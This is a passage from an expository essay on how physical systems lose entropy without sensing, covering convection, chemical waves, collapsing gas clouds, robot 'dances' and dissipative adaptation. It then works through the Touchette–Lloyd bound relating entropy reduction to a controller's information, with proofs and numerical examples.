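A simple estimate makes this result less surprising. For a given total energy, a fluid has the most entropy when its temperature is the same everywhere. If the temperature instead varies evenly from bottom to top by a small fraction δ of its average, the entropy falls short of the maximum by cδ²/24 per molecule, where c is the heat capacity per molecule. Convection can carry the same amount of heat as conduction with a smaller temperature difference, so it leaves the entropy closer to the maximum.

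These differences are all tiny. With a one-degree temperature difference across the layer of water, the shortfall is about six millionths of a bit per molecule, compared with the 3.8 bits per molecule that water loses when it freezes.

Experimenters usually fix the temperatures of the plates instead of the flow of heat, which makes the comparison harder. *Thermodynamics for Non-equilibrium Pattern Formation* (2011) argues that the exchange of warm and cool fluid that starts convection raises the entropy of the layer. *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation* (2012) finds that the convecting layer has less entropy than the conducting one, but that the reservoirs that supply and remove the heat gain enough entropy that the total always rises. In the 2012 calculation, the part of the layer's entropy difference due to temperature is about eight orders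 of magnitude larger than the part due to the kinetic energy of the visible motion.

Whether convection lowers or raises the fluid's entropy probably depends on how strong the convection is. Rolls make the temperature vary from side to side, which lowers the entropy, but they also even it out from top to bottom, which raises it. For idealized plates that exert no drag on the fluid, a short calculation shows that just above the threshold for convection the first effect outweighs the second by 4 to 3, so the rolls have slightly less entropy than still fluid. In vigorous convection, the layer is all at one temperature except for thin films next to the plates, and the entropy should be higher than with conduction. Small details can also reverse the sign of the difference, since changing the layer's average temperature by about 0.00014 degrees changes the entropy by as much as the whole shortfall.

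Still water between unequally heated plates may also be the wrong baseline. Before heating, the whole layer was at the temperature of the upper plate. Warming the lower plate by one degree raises the layer's average temperature by half a degree and adds about 0.02 bits of entropy per molecule, over 3000 times the shortfall. So the convecting layer has more entropy than the same water had before the experiment.

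The result is different again if we count only visible patterns of flow. A still layer has one pattern, so its entropy is zero. When rolls form, chance disturbances determine whether the roll at a given place turns clockwise or anticlockwise, so the entropy rises to at least one bit. But if the experimenters had first stirred the water at random, many different flows would have settled into a few arrangements of rolls, and the entropy of the visible pattern would have fallen. This would be a real reduction without a controller, though a very small one in bits.

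### Landauer's objection

These calculations are of interest partly because researchers hoped entropy would explain which pattern a driven system settles into. Comparing the free energies of ice and liquid water at a fixed temperature and pressure shows which is stable. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1975 that no similar comparison works in general for driven steady states. If a system has two locally stable states, one can change how often it passes between them without changing anything near either state. Quantities that describe only the neighbourhoods of the two states therefore can't determine which is more probable.

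Thermal noise jostles a particle between two identical valleys, A and B, separated by a ridge. Climbing from either valley to the top takes 10 units of energy, where one unit is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. At a uniform temperature, the particle spends equal time in each valley.

Heating one stretch of the slope on A's side to twice the temperature makes the noise there twice as strong, so if 6 of the 10 units of climb lie on that stretch, they count as only 3. The effective climb is then 7 units from A and 10 from B, and the particle becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely to be in B as in A. The bottoms of both valleys are unchanged, and a particle resting in A still has the same entropy as one resting in B.

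Landauer (1978), in *Stability in the dissipative steady state*, argues that systems that depend on a continuous inflow of energy resemble systems at equilibrium in many ways but are more sensitive to noise.

Such systems can still have an entropy. *Entropy Changes in the Steady State far from Equilibrium* defines one in the usual statistical way and recovers dS = dQ/T for slow changes, provided that T measures the strength of the fluctuations and Q excludes the steady losses. Nicolis and Prigogine maintained that a quantity called excess entropy shows whether a steady state is stable, because it changes in only one direction as the system recovers from a disturbance. *The "Excess Entropy" around Nonequilibrium Steady States* gives an explicit counterexample.

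Claims (1) and (2) concern how much entropy a process removes, which remains well defined under Landauer's argument. But the argument undermines the common inference that a system must have lost entropy to reach a stable pattern.

### Chemical waves

In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, which Boris Belousov discovered in the 1950s and Anatol Zhabotinsky later developed, a mixture of bromate, an organic acid and a metal catalyst switches repeatedly between two colours. In a shallow dish, rings and spirals of colour spread through the liquid. Where the catalyst is in one form, the reaction speeds up and converts nearby catalyst to the same form. A slower reaction then changes it back.

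Suppose that half of the catalyst ions are oxidized. The pattern then has at most 1 bit less entropy per catalyst ion than an even mixture with the same totals. In the even mixture, an ion's form has an entropy of 1 bit even when its position is known. That entropy falls to zero if the two forms occupy completely separate bands, because an ion's position then determines its form. At a typical concentration of a thousandth of a mole per litre, there is one catalyst ion for about every 55,000 water molecules.

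But the dish may never have held that even mixture. If all of the catalyst starts in one form, this entropy is zero before any pattern appears and rises when the second form does. The reaction also uses up far larger quantities of fuel, and in a closed dish the waves eventually die out. The reaction illustrates well how a pattern can form without a designer, but its coloured bands alone do not show that the liquid lost entropy.

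### A shrinking gas cloud

A star forms when a cloud of gas contracts under its own gravity, and here the loss of entropy is large. Once the gas is dense enough for pressure to nearly balance gravity, it obeys the virial theorem,

2K + U = 0,

where K is the kinetic energy of the particles and U is their gravitational energy, which is negative. For an ideal gas, K is proportional to the temperature T. For a cloud of radius R that keeps the same shape as it shrinks, U is proportional to −1/R. The temperature is therefore proportional to 1/R.

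The total energy K + U equals −K. When the cloud radiates energy, its total energy falls, so K rises and the cloud gets hotter.

Up to a constant, the entropy of an ideal gas per particle is

S/N = k_B (3 ln R + (3/2) ln T).

When the radius of the gas halves, its volume shrinks to an eighth, which removes 3 bits per particle. The temperature doubles, which widens the range of velocities and adds back 1.5 bits. The gas therefore loses 1.5 bits per particle each time its radius halves, or about 15 bits per particle over a thousandfold contraction.

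The outgoing heat gives the same answer. As the temperature rises by dT, each particle's share of the radiated energy is (3/2)k_B dT. Dividing by T and integrating from T to 2T gives (3/2)k_B ln 2, or 1.5 bits.

The radiation carries away much more entropy than this because it leaves from the surface, which is far cooler than the interior. Suppose the interior averages two million kelvin and the surface is at 4000 kelvin. While the radius halves, the escaping light carries about 1400 bits for every particle in the cloud, nearly a thousand times what the gas loses. The night sky is cold and dark enough to absorb this light, just as the frosty air is cold enough to absorb heat from the tray of water.

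The calculation assumes a slowly contracting ideal gas of single particles, so it does not cover the earliest stage of collapse. The cloud is then so transparent that it radiates heat as fast as compression supplies it. Its temperature barely changes, and the gas loses the full 3 bits of entropy per particle each time the radius halves.

Wallace (2009), in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, compares the gas of the early universe with the matter now in stars and estimates that the entropy has fallen by about 25 k_B, or 36 bits, per proton or neutron. He calls the estimate extremely crude, and the density he uses for the early gas, 10¹⁴ particles per cubic metre, looks much too high. Working back from today's average density gives about 3 × 10⁸, which raises the loss to about 54 bits.

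### Does clumping raise entropy?

Many physicists say the opposite, that gravitational clumping raises entropy. Roger Penrose has argued that the smooth gas left by the Big Bang therefore had very low entropy. *Thermal gravity, black holes and cosmological entropy* gives a common explanation, that gravity attracts over long distances and nothing screens it. Ordinary gases, whose particles interact only at short range, have the most entropy when they spread out evenly.

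*Upper and Lower Bounds on Gravitational Entropy* (2007) summarizes one part of Penrose's case, his suggestion that gravity's own degrees of freedom are inactive in a uniform universe and become active once matter clumps. One candidate measure is the Weyl curvature, the part of spacetime curvature that produces tides and gravitational waves. It vanishes in a perfectly uniform universe and grows as matter gathers. But *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) notes that the entropy of a general gravitational field is still unknown.

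Wallace argues that the gravitational field's own entropy is irrelevant to most of astrophysics, where gravity acts only as a force between particles. He then considers a uniform cloud that contracts while its total energy stays fixed. The shrinking volume lowers the cloud's entropy, but the gas also heats up, which raises it, and at first the heating has the larger effect. Entropy reaches its maximum when 2K + U = 0, where K is the cloud's kinetic energy and U its gravitational potential energy. Even a cloud that starts at absolute zero reaches this point once its radius has halved. Further contraction at the same energy would lower the total entropy, so it happens only if energy can leave the cloud.

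So Penrose and the virial calculation are consistent. When a star forms, the total entropy of gas and radiation rises, as the second law requires, while the entropy of the gas alone falls. Wallace quotes several philosophers and physicists who confuse these two entropies by saying, in general terms, that clumped matter has more entropy.

Wallace also disputes how much of the entropy around us comes from clumping. A typical star contracts for about ten million years and then fuses hydrogen for about ten billion, radiating at a similar power in both phases. Most of the entropy it adds to the universe therefore comes from fusion.

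Energy can also move from one part of a system to another. A globular cluster is a dense ball of about a million old stars, with very little gas. When energy passes from the core to the outer stars, the core shrinks and its stars speed up, while the outer part expands and its stars slow down. Faster stars mean a hotter core, so still more energy flows outward. Astronomers call this runaway the gravothermal catastrophe. The core loses entropy but the cluster as a whole gains it, so whether this is a counterexample depends on whether the system is taken to be the core or the whole cluster.

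Black holes are an exception, because the collapsed object has an enormous entropy. The standard Bekenstein-Hawking formula gives a black hole of three solar masses more than 10²⁰ bits of entropy for each proton or neutron that went into it. Wallace treats black holes as a special case rather than the natural end of a trend. The entropy of an ordinary star falls as the star gets denser, but it rises when a star collapses into a black hole.

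### Clumping without collisions

Dark matter appears to clump without radiating and almost without collisions. Each particle moves in the smooth gravitational field of all the others. A cloud of dark matter can be described by its density in a space whose coordinates are position and velocity. As the particles move, this density flows like an incompressible fluid. The distribution stretches and folds, but every small region keeps its volume and density.

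The fine-grained entropy, calculated from the exact distribution, therefore stays constant. The folds eventually become too thin for any instrument to resolve. An observer who averages over them calculates a coarse-grained entropy, which is higher than the original.

If a clump contracts to half its radius, the entropy of the particles' positions falls by about 3 bits per particle. The joint entropy of positions and velocities is fixed, and it equals the entropy of the positions plus the average entropy of the velocities at a known position. That average must therefore rise by the same amount. Someone who counted only positions, for example from a map of the sky, would report a reduction in entropy even though the joint entropy had not changed.

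### Robots that fall into step

In an experiment with small robots, by contrast, position and orientation are the natural variables to count. In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) studied robots they call smarticles (smart active particles). Each has three links about 5 centimetres long, joined by two motorized hinges, and resembles a staple with flapping arms. The arms do not touch the table, so a smarticle cannot travel on its own, but several inside a ring push one another around.

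The researchers put three robots called smarticles in a fixed ring and programmed them all to repeat the same four arm movements every two seconds. Before each run, the robots moved randomly and independently for two minutes to scramble their arrangement. They then followed the programmed pattern for ten minutes while an overhead camera recorded their positions. A radio pulse kept the arms in time, but the researchers did not use it to send the robots information about their positions. The circuit boards also carried light sensors and accelerometers, which the experiment did not need.

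The robots fell into what Chvykov and colleagues call dances, repeating an orderly sequence of movements as a group. Occasionally a disturbance broke up a dance, and the robots drifted until they fell into another. More than 99 per cent of the probability lay in 0.1 per cent of the accessible arrangements, which the researchers illustrate with simulation data.

If all accessible arrangements were equally likely at the start, putting 99 per cent of the probability into a thousandth of them removes at least 9.8 bits of entropy. This figure is approximate because the true starting distribution was probably not quite uniform. The heat from the robots' batteries adds far more entropy than this. In a ten-minute run, each battery releases roughly a hundred joules, which adds about 5 × 10²² bits to the room.

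Chvykov and colleagues explain the dances by analogy with particles in an unevenly heated fluid. Particles wander out of hot regions faster than out of cold ones, so they accumulate where it is cold. If the rate of wandering at a place is D, the probability of finding a particle there is proportional to 1/D.

For the robots, each possible arrangement q plays the part of a place. The researchers start from q, let the robots run for a short time, and record how the arrangement changes. They summarize the spread of these changes in a covariance matrix C(q) and define the rattling of the arrangement as

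R(q) = ½ log det C(q).

Rattling is high when the pushes are strong and irregular. A large but regular motion adds little to it, because the arrangement keeps returning to where it was. The predicted long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−γR(q)), where γ is a constant close to 1. The group leaves high-rattling arrangements quickly and stays for a long time in those where its movements happen to fit together.

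Chvykov and colleagues predict probabilities from local measurements, but they accept Landauer's point that no such method can work in general. They claim only that theirs works approximately when the dynamics are complicated enough to resemble random wandering, and they note that fine tuning can produce exceptions. The rule fitted a simulation of 15 robots well. In a harder test with three real robots, γ departed somewhat from 1, but rattling still correlated with probability.

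The researchers also changed the arm movements. Two slightly different patterns, A and B, led to dances that hardly overlapped. When the robots switched at random between A and B, the only arrangements that survived were those common to both. The formula for the mixture is

1/p(A+B) ∝ 1/p(A) + 1/p(B),

so an arrangement needs a high probability under both patterns. One with a probability of 0.1 under each gets a relative weight of 0.05, while one with 0.2 under A and 0.0002 under B gets only about 0.0002. When the researchers made some of the arm movements random, the dances became less stable and finally melted away.

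Suppose someone tosses a coin before each run to choose pattern A or B. The choice has no mutual information with the starting arrangement, so the policy is blind. By the end, the arrangement carries nearly one bit of information about which pattern was running. The experiment removes entropy and produces a close match between the robots and their driving pattern, although the pattern never depends on where the robots are.

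Flocking animals sense where their neighbours are and how they are moving, but simpler particles can also flock. In *Flocking at a distance in active granular matter* (2014), short rods on a vibrating surface move forward because of their shape, and when enough beads surround them, even a few rods line up and travel together. *Shape Anisotropy Governs Organization of Active Rods* (2026) reports experiments and simulations with light-propelled microscopic rods. As the researchers changed the rods' shape and packing density, the rods went from independent wandering to swarming, turbulence, flocking, large clusters and finally jamming. The researchers value the system partly because it separates physical causes of such behaviour from biological ones. Lining up narrows the range of directions, but the entropy of the whole collection also depends on positions and speeds, so flocking alone does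 not show whether that entropy has risen or fallen.

Some decentralized systems still use sensing. *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles* (2025) describes a group of robots called smarticles that moves in response to light without a central control unit. Because the robots themselves must respond to the light, each can act as a small controller even though none is in charge of the group.

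### Dissipative adaptation

Jeremy England, a physicist who co-wrote the robot study, had earlier proposed a broader idea called dissipative adaptation. It starts from a standard result about systems in contact with a heat bath at temperature T. A sequence of events that releases heat Q into the bath is e^(Q/k_BT) times as likely as the same sequence in reverse. A change that releases 10 k_BT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

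England suggested that a driven system will therefore tend to accumulate changes that were hard to undo because they absorbed work from the drive and released it as heat. Over time, the system's structure may look well suited to absorbing energy from that particular drive. If this is right, apparent adaptation can arise without sensing, reproduction or natural selection.

The main criticism is that the formula compares a change only with its own reverse. Suppose a system in state X can move to state Y, releasing 10 k_BT, or to state Z, releasing 3 k_BT. It moves to Y on average once a century and to Z about once a second. After a minute the system will almost certainly have visited Z and not Y, although moving to Y releases more heat and is much harder to reverse. To predict the outcome, one needs the rates, which depend on the barriers between states, as in Landauer's example of the two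 valleys.

Dissipation therefore can't be a general measure of how well a system has adapted. A system can also release a lot of heat without lowering its own entropy. A brick sliding to a stop releases heat, but it ends slightly warmer than it began, so its entropy has risen. The robot study avoids some of these difficulties because it predicts where the group will settle from how irregularly each arrangement moves, not from how much heat it releases.

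### Which entropy falls, and compared with what

The contracting gas cloud is the case most like freezing water, because it loses a large amount of thermodynamic entropy compared with its earlier state and nothing senses the gas. The robots are a clear example of Shannon entropy falling at the scale of everyday objects. Convection is a much weaker example than people usually think.

| Process | Entropy of what | Compared with | Change |
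|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | The fluid | Conduction with the same energy and heat flow | Rises, in Kita's calculations |
| Convection | The fluid | Conduction between plates at the same temperatures | Sign disputed, and probably depends on the strength of convection |
| Convection | The fluid | The same fluid before heating | Rises |
| Convection | The visible flow pattern | A still layer | Rises by at least 1 bit |
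| Convection | The visible flow pattern | A randomly stirred layer | Falls |
| Belousov–Zhabotinsky waves | The form of the catalyst at a known position | An even mixture with the same totals | Falls by at most 1 bit per catalyst ion |
| Slow contraction of a gas cloud | The gas | The cloud at twice the radius | Falls by 1.5 bits per particle |
| Slow contraction of a gas cloud | The gas and its radiation | The cloud at twice the radius | Rises |
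| Collisionless clumping | Exact positions and velocities | The cloud before clumping | Stays constant |
| Collisionless clumping | Positions alone | A clump at twice the radius | Falls by about 3 bits per particle |
| Formation of a black hole | The collapsing object | The star that collapsed | Rises enormously |
| Three robots in a ring | Positions and orientations | All accessible arrangements equally likely | Falls by at least 9.8 bits |

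## Subtracting what blind dynamics can do: the Touchette–Lloyd bound

Freezing water, contracting gas clouds and jostling robots all lose entropy without anything measuring them. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality allows for such cases by subtracting the most entropy reduction achievable without measurement. Its proof takes only a few lines and shows why the inequality attributes no information to freezing water, and why it fails to detect many controllers that do take measurements.

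### What an action can do to a range of states

In Touchette and Lloyd's model, the controller's state C selects an action, a possibly random rule that takes the system from its starting state X to its final state X′. They distinguish one-to-one, many-to-one and one-to-many actions, which affect entropy differently.

Suppose the coin is under one of eight cups. A one-to-one action moves coins that start under different cups to different cups. For example, it could move the coin one place to the right, or from the last cup to the first. The uncertainty about where the coin is stays the same, however large it was before the action.

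A many-to-one action sends several starting states to the same end state. Suppose someone tilts the table so that a coin in any of cups 1 to 4 slides to cup 1, and a coin in any of cups 5 to 8 slides to cup 2. If all eight cups were equally likely, the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1. But if the coin could only have been in cup 1 or cup 5, with equal chances, the entropy is 1 bit both before and after the tilt. The same action can therefore remove 2 bits or none, depending on the starting distribution.

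A one-to-many action adds randomness. A coin known to be in cup 3 has zero entropy, and shaking the table until it could be in any cup raises its entropy to 3 bits. Physical processes often combine these effects. Thermal motion can carry a single arrangement of liquid water to many arrangements of ice, but ice has so many fewer arrangements than liquid that the entropy still falls.

The blind baseline B is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove from any start. Random policies need no separate treatment. A controller that picks levers at random produces a mixture of the final distributions that the single levers would give, and a mixture has at least as much entropy as its components have on average. Some single lever therefore always removes at least as much entropy as the random policy, as Touchette and Lloyd prove.

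If the actions involve no randomness, the baseline is log₂ k bits, where k is the size of the largest group of starting states that any one action sends to the same final state. Someone who sees the final state can narrow the starting state down to at most k possibilities, so the action can't have removed more than log₂ k bits. It removes exactly that much when the k states are equally likely and no others are possible. The baseline is 2 bits for the tilt, which merges four cups, and zero for moving the coin one place to the right, which merges none.

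### The proof

The theorem states that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C).

In a numerical example of the proof, the controller can choose between the tilt just described and one that sends cups 1 to 4 to cup 2 and cups 5 to 8 to cup 1. The baseline is still 2 bits. A camera reports whether the coin is in cups 1 to 4 or cups 5 to 8, and the controller picks the tilt that brings the coin to cup 1. The entropy falls from 3 bits to zero. This reduction is the most the theorem allows, because it equals the 2-bit baseline plus the 1 bit of information from the camera.

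The proof begins by sorting many runs of the process into groups by the action the controller took. Here one group contains the runs that began in cups 1 to 4, and the other contains those that began in cups 5 to 8.

Within a group the controller always did the same thing. A blind controller that always took that action would have had exactly the same effect on the same starting states. So a sighted policy is equivalent to a set of blind policies, each acting only on the states that triggered it, which *Proof Explained* describes as the key insight. The baseline limits what any blind policy can do from any start, so it also limits the reduction within each group. For the group in which the controller took action c,

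H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ B.

In the example, each group starts with four possible cups and ends with one, so the reduction is the full 2 bits. Averaging over the groups gives

H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.

The next step puts the groups back together. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. So H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and therefore

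H(X′) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B,

and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C, which completes the proof.

The two sides are equal when every action removes the full baseline from its own group and the final state carries no information about which action was taken. Both conditions hold for the two tilts but fail for most controllers, so the theorem's lower bound on the information is usually below the actual amount.

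In their 2000 proof, Touchette and Lloyd instead include enough of the surroundings to make the whole closed, so that its total entropy can't change. The entropy the system loses then equals the entropy the surroundings gain, plus the initial mutual information between the two, minus the final mutual information. When water freezes, the surroundings' gain can account for the whole loss. Only the initial mutual information requires something to have held information about the system beforehand.

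### A bit, a reset and a guessing game

In Touchette and Lloyd's controlled-NOT gate example, a controller can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. Neither action merges states, so the baseline is zero and the controller must sense at least one bit of information for each bit of entropy it removes.

Acting blindly can increase entropy. Suppose the bit is 0 with probability 0.89, so its entropy is 0.5 bits. A controller that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the bit raises the entropy to 1 bit.

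Now suppose that the sensor misreads the bit 11 per cent of the time, and that the controller flips the bit whenever the reading is 1. If 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, the reading supplies 0.5 bits of information and the controller removes 0.5 bits of entropy. If the bit instead started as 0 with probability 0.89, the reading supplies about 0.21 bits but the controller removes no entropy, because the bit ends with the same 11 per cent chance of being 1 that it had at the start.

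For the rule that sends all 32 five-digit strings to the same string, the baseline is 5 bits, and the excess reduction can be negative. If only four strings were possible at the start, the rule removes 2 bits, so the excess is −3 bits even though the rule removed all the entropy there was.

In the guessing game from *Proof Explained*, only a correct guess turns the string into 00000. Guessing 11111 therefore merges 11111 with 00000. No guess merges more than two strings, so the baseline is 1 bit.

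Suppose all 32 strings are equally likely, and the controller sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last. It turns the 16 strings that end in 1 into 00000 and leaves the other 16 unchanged, one of which is already 00000. The final string is therefore 00000 with probability 17/32 and each of fifteen others with probability 1/32, so the final entropy is 2.83 bits. From this, the theorem shows only that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, although it has 4.

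The missing 2.83 bits correspond to the two inequalities in the proof. About 1.89 of them are lost when the groups are put back together, because the guess can usually be worked out from the final string. For example, a final string of 10110 can only have followed the guess 10111. The other 0.94 are lost because nearly every guess does not narrow its own group. Once the controller has seen four digits, two strings are possible, and there are usually still two after the guess.

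An observer who also knew the guesses could avoid the larger loss and certify about 3.06 bits. But *Proof Explained* points out that someone who knows the actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly. The theorem is most useful to an observer who sees only the system. That observer can still certify more by trying other starting distributions. For example, if the string always ends in 1, the controller always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem certifies 3 bits.

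*Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. No blind policy can lower the entropy in this game, so the baseline is zero. The table gives the results, in bits, for the same controller in both games.

| Effect of a wrong guess | Strings possible at the start | Entropy removed | Blind baseline | Information certified | Information the controller had |
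|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String unchanged | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| String unchanged | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| String scrambled | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
| String scrambled | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

### Freezing falls within the baseline

Turning a freezer to its coldest setting without first examining the water is a blind action, just like leaving a tray out in the frost. The 3.8 bits per molecule that the water loses therefore lie within the baseline, and the theorem does not imply that anything had information about the water. The same is true of leaving a gas cloud to contract and of switching on the robots' arm movements.

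However, a zero excess means only that the size of the reduction is no evidence of sensing. Sensing may still have occurred. For example, someone could fill the water with sensors, use their readings to decide when to open the freezer door, and still get a zero excess.

### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The inequality is false if we compare a controller with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution, although that comparison would be more natural. The harsher guessing game is a counterexample.

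Suppose the string is equally likely to be 10101 or 01010, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that sees the string always guesses correctly, so the string always ends as 00000. The controller has removed 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information.

The best blind policy from this start is to guess one of the two strings. Half the time the guess is wrong, and any of 31 strings may then appear. The final entropy is about 3.48 bits, 2.48 more than at the start. The sighted controller therefore ends with about 3.48 bits less entropy than the best blind one, although it had only one bit of information.

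The sighted controller gains so much because seeing the string leaves only one possibility. A blind controller that always guessed 10101 would also do perfectly if the string were always 10101. Sensing replaces a starting distribution on which blind action does badly with one on which it does well. The proof applies the baseline to each group of runs separately, so the baseline has to cover the narrower distributions within the groups.

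This condition is easy to miss. Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 paper describes the baseline only as the maximum that open-loop control can obtain, and the 2004 paper adds that the maximum is taken over all starting distributions. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) states the one-step result relative to the best open-loop strategy for the final state. In that form, the result fails for the example of the two strings.

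A drawback of the condition is that the baseline includes starting distributions that may never occur. In the milder guessing game with 32 equally likely strings, the best blind policy removes only 0.06 bits, but the theorem still subtracts a full bit because that much could be removed from a hypothetical start in which only two strings are possible.

For water the deduction can be far larger. Suppose the air is just below 0 °C and the possible starting states include steam at 100 °C. Cooling, condensing and freezing the steam removes about 27 bits per molecule, so the baseline is at least that high. Liquid water at 0 °C has only about 11 bits of entropy per molecule, measured from its single state of lowest energy, so a controller that starts with liquid water could not exceed the baseline even if it removed all of that entropy.

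One can leave out the steam if everyone agrees that the tray starts as liquid water at 0 °C. The proof needs the baseline to cover only the distributions that remain within the groups after sensing, and those all describe liquid water. The baseline then drops to 3.8 bits. That leaves about 7 bits per molecule of entropy in the ice, and a controller that removed any of it would get credit. The verdict on the same controller and the same water thus depends on which other starts one regards as possible. (Comparing the controller with something other than a blind policy would be a larger change.)

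### A lever that nobody pulls

The baseline also covers actions that the controller never takes. For the controller that reads a single bit and flips it if it is 1, the theorem certifies 1 bit of information. If we add a third action that resets the bit to 0 regardless of its value, the controller can ignore it and behave exactly as before. But the reset merges both states, so the baseline rises from zero to 1 bit, and the certified information falls from 1 bit to zero.

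If one of the available actions sends every state to the same final state, the baseline equals the greatest entropy the system can have. No controller can remove more than that, so the theorem can never show that a controller used information about the state. For example, sorting a shuffled pack of cards by looking at each one removes about 226 bits of entropy. If the sorter could also have swapped the pack for a new one, already in order, a blind policy could have removed the same 226 bits. The theorem then can't show that the sorter used any information, even though they looked at all 52 cards.

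The theorem can certify at most the starting entropy minus the baseline, so less information is hidden when the actions contract the range less strongly. For example, a system with 32 equally likely states starts with 5 bits of entropy. If the strongest action merges the states in pairs, the baseline is 1 bit and the theorem can certify up to 4 bits of information. If the strongest action merges them in groups of 16, the baseline is 4 bits and the theorem can certify at most 1 bit.

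This difficulty is common because many physical systems settle into a narrow range of states if left alone for long enough. With the heating off and the windows open, a house reaches the outdoor temperature whatever temperature it started at. If the outdoor temperature is steady and known, this blind action narrows the range of indoor temperatures about as well as a thermostat does. The final temperature is quite different, but that difference does not affect the entropy. The theorem's lower bound on the thermostat's information would therefore be zero or close to it, even though a thermostat works by sensing.

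The theorem is more informative when blind action is weak. It works well for the flipped bit and the harsher guessing game because their dynamics never narrow the range of states by themselves. It is useful for finding sensors in nature only in systems that would otherwise spread out or stay as they are.

### How efficiently a controller uses information

As a formula, Touchette and Lloyd's efficiency ratio is

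η = [H(X′ under blind control) − H(X′ under sighted control)] / I(X;C).

Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre track, and a sensor reports which of eight equal segments it is in. The controller shifts the object by the distance from the middle of that segment to the target. The sensor supplies 3 bits of information. The object's possible positions now span an eighth of a metre, so the controller has removed 3 bits of entropy, and its efficiency is 1.

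Noise in the readings lowers the efficiency, because the same reading can then come from widely different positions. Suppose the position and the noise are both normally distributed, and the controller subtracts the whole reading. By Touchette and Lloyd's formulas, if the position's variance is 15 times the noise's, the sensor supplies 2 bits and the controller removes 1.95. If it is only 3 times the noise's, the sensor supplies 1 bit and the controller removes 0.79. The efficiency approaches 1 as the noise becomes negligible.

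Efficiency as Touchette and Lloyd define it can exceed 1, although they treat 1 as the maximum. Their formula compares the two policies from the same start, and this difference can be larger than the information. In the example of the two strings, the ratio is 3.48. To guarantee a maximum of 1, the numerator has to be the excess reduction, measured from the full blind baseline. In the milder guessing game with 32 equally likely strings, the controller's efficiency is 0.53 compared with the best blind policy from the same start, but 0.29 if the numerator is the excess.

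Neither version suits a system with strong contraction. When the reset lever is installed but unused, the controller that reads the bit perfectly and flips it when needed has an efficiency of zero.

### Processes that take time

The theorem covers a single round of sensing and acting, but water takes hours to freeze. Touchette and Lloyd explain why one can't divide that time into short intervals and add up the results. The entropy removed in an interval shrinks as the interval gets shorter, but the mutual information between controller and system doesn't have to. A controller may still have information it acquired in earlier intervals. Every new interval would count that information again, so the information per second would grow without limit as the intervals shrank.

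The definition of a blind policy also needs to change. When a coin toss chooses the robots' pattern of arm movements, the pattern and the robots' arrangement share information after a few minutes. A test that requires zero mutual information then would wrongly classify the policy as sighted, even though nothing has sensed the robots.

Touchette and Lloyd deal with both problems by taking the controller's past actions as known. They calculate the entropy that remains for someone who knows this history, and they count only the information about the system that the latest action adds to it. Dividing by the length of the interval and letting it shrink gives, if the limit exists,

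rate of entropy reduction ≤ blind rate + rate of new information.

A policy is now blind if its rate of new information is zero. The coin toss is blind by this definition because someone who knows which pattern the robots have been following learns nothing more about their arrangement from its continuing.

This version also covers the freezer's thermostat, which does sense something. If 18 grams of water freeze in three hours, they lose about 2 × 10²⁰ bits per second on average. A thermostat that decides once a second whether to run the compressor supplies at most one bit of new information per second, even if every decision depends on the state of the water. Practically all of the entropy reduction must therefore come from the blind rate.

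Adding up separate steps is less reliable when the history is left out. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* calls the multi-step version of the bound very weak because it omits correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and some strategies may violate it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* reports analogous results for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback.

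### Information without any fall in entropy

Some dynamics spread states out so strongly that a controller has to gather information just to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

r x (1 − x),

and then applies the same rule to the result, over and over. With r = 3.7825 the values jump about erratically. Two nearby starting values move apart by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, so the entropy of a narrow range of values grows by about 0.59 bits per step.

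Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories using a method devised by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, which changes r slightly whenever the measured x is close to a target, here about 0.7356. After the controller had brought the trajectories close to the target, the entropy stayed nearly constant, so the reduction per step was zero. Under blind control the entropy would have grown, so the baseline is a reduction of −0.59 bits per step. The controller must therefore have gathered at least 0.59 bits of information per step.

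The theorem also predicts that if the sensor can only tell which small interval x is in, the controller can't confine x to a range narrower than about 1.5 times that interval's width. The simulated ranges were slightly wider than this limit. When the sensor had normally distributed noise instead, the spread was well above the corresponding limit, which is consistent with the lower efficiency of controllers that subtract a noisy reading.

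The baseline is negative only for narrow ranges near the target. Near x = 0.5, the same rule squeezes neighbouring values together, more strongly the closer a range lies to that point. Including those starting ranges would raise the baseline without limit, and the theorem could not be used to certify anything. Touchette and Lloyd can leave them out because this controller acts only when x is near the target, but an observer who did not know that would have no reason to exclude them.

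### Certified information is not an amount of optimization

The frost removes a great deal of entropy from the water, but the theorem does not imply that any information was used. The controller of the logistic map must use at least 0.59 bits of information per step, according to the theorem, even though it removes no entropy. Many people would call the controlled map optimization but not the frost, which makes the excess reduction an appealing measure of optimization.

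However, the excess is only a lower bound on the information, and it can understate the true amount by anything from zero to all of it. The controller in the guessing games followed the same policy with the same 4 bits of information each time, yet its excess ranged from 1.17 to 4 bits. Installing a reset lever that nobody pulled reduced another controller's excess from 1 bit to zero. It would be strange if the amount of optimization a controller performs could change while its behavior stays the same.

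Knowing the exact information would not solve the problem either, because wasted information would then count as optimization.

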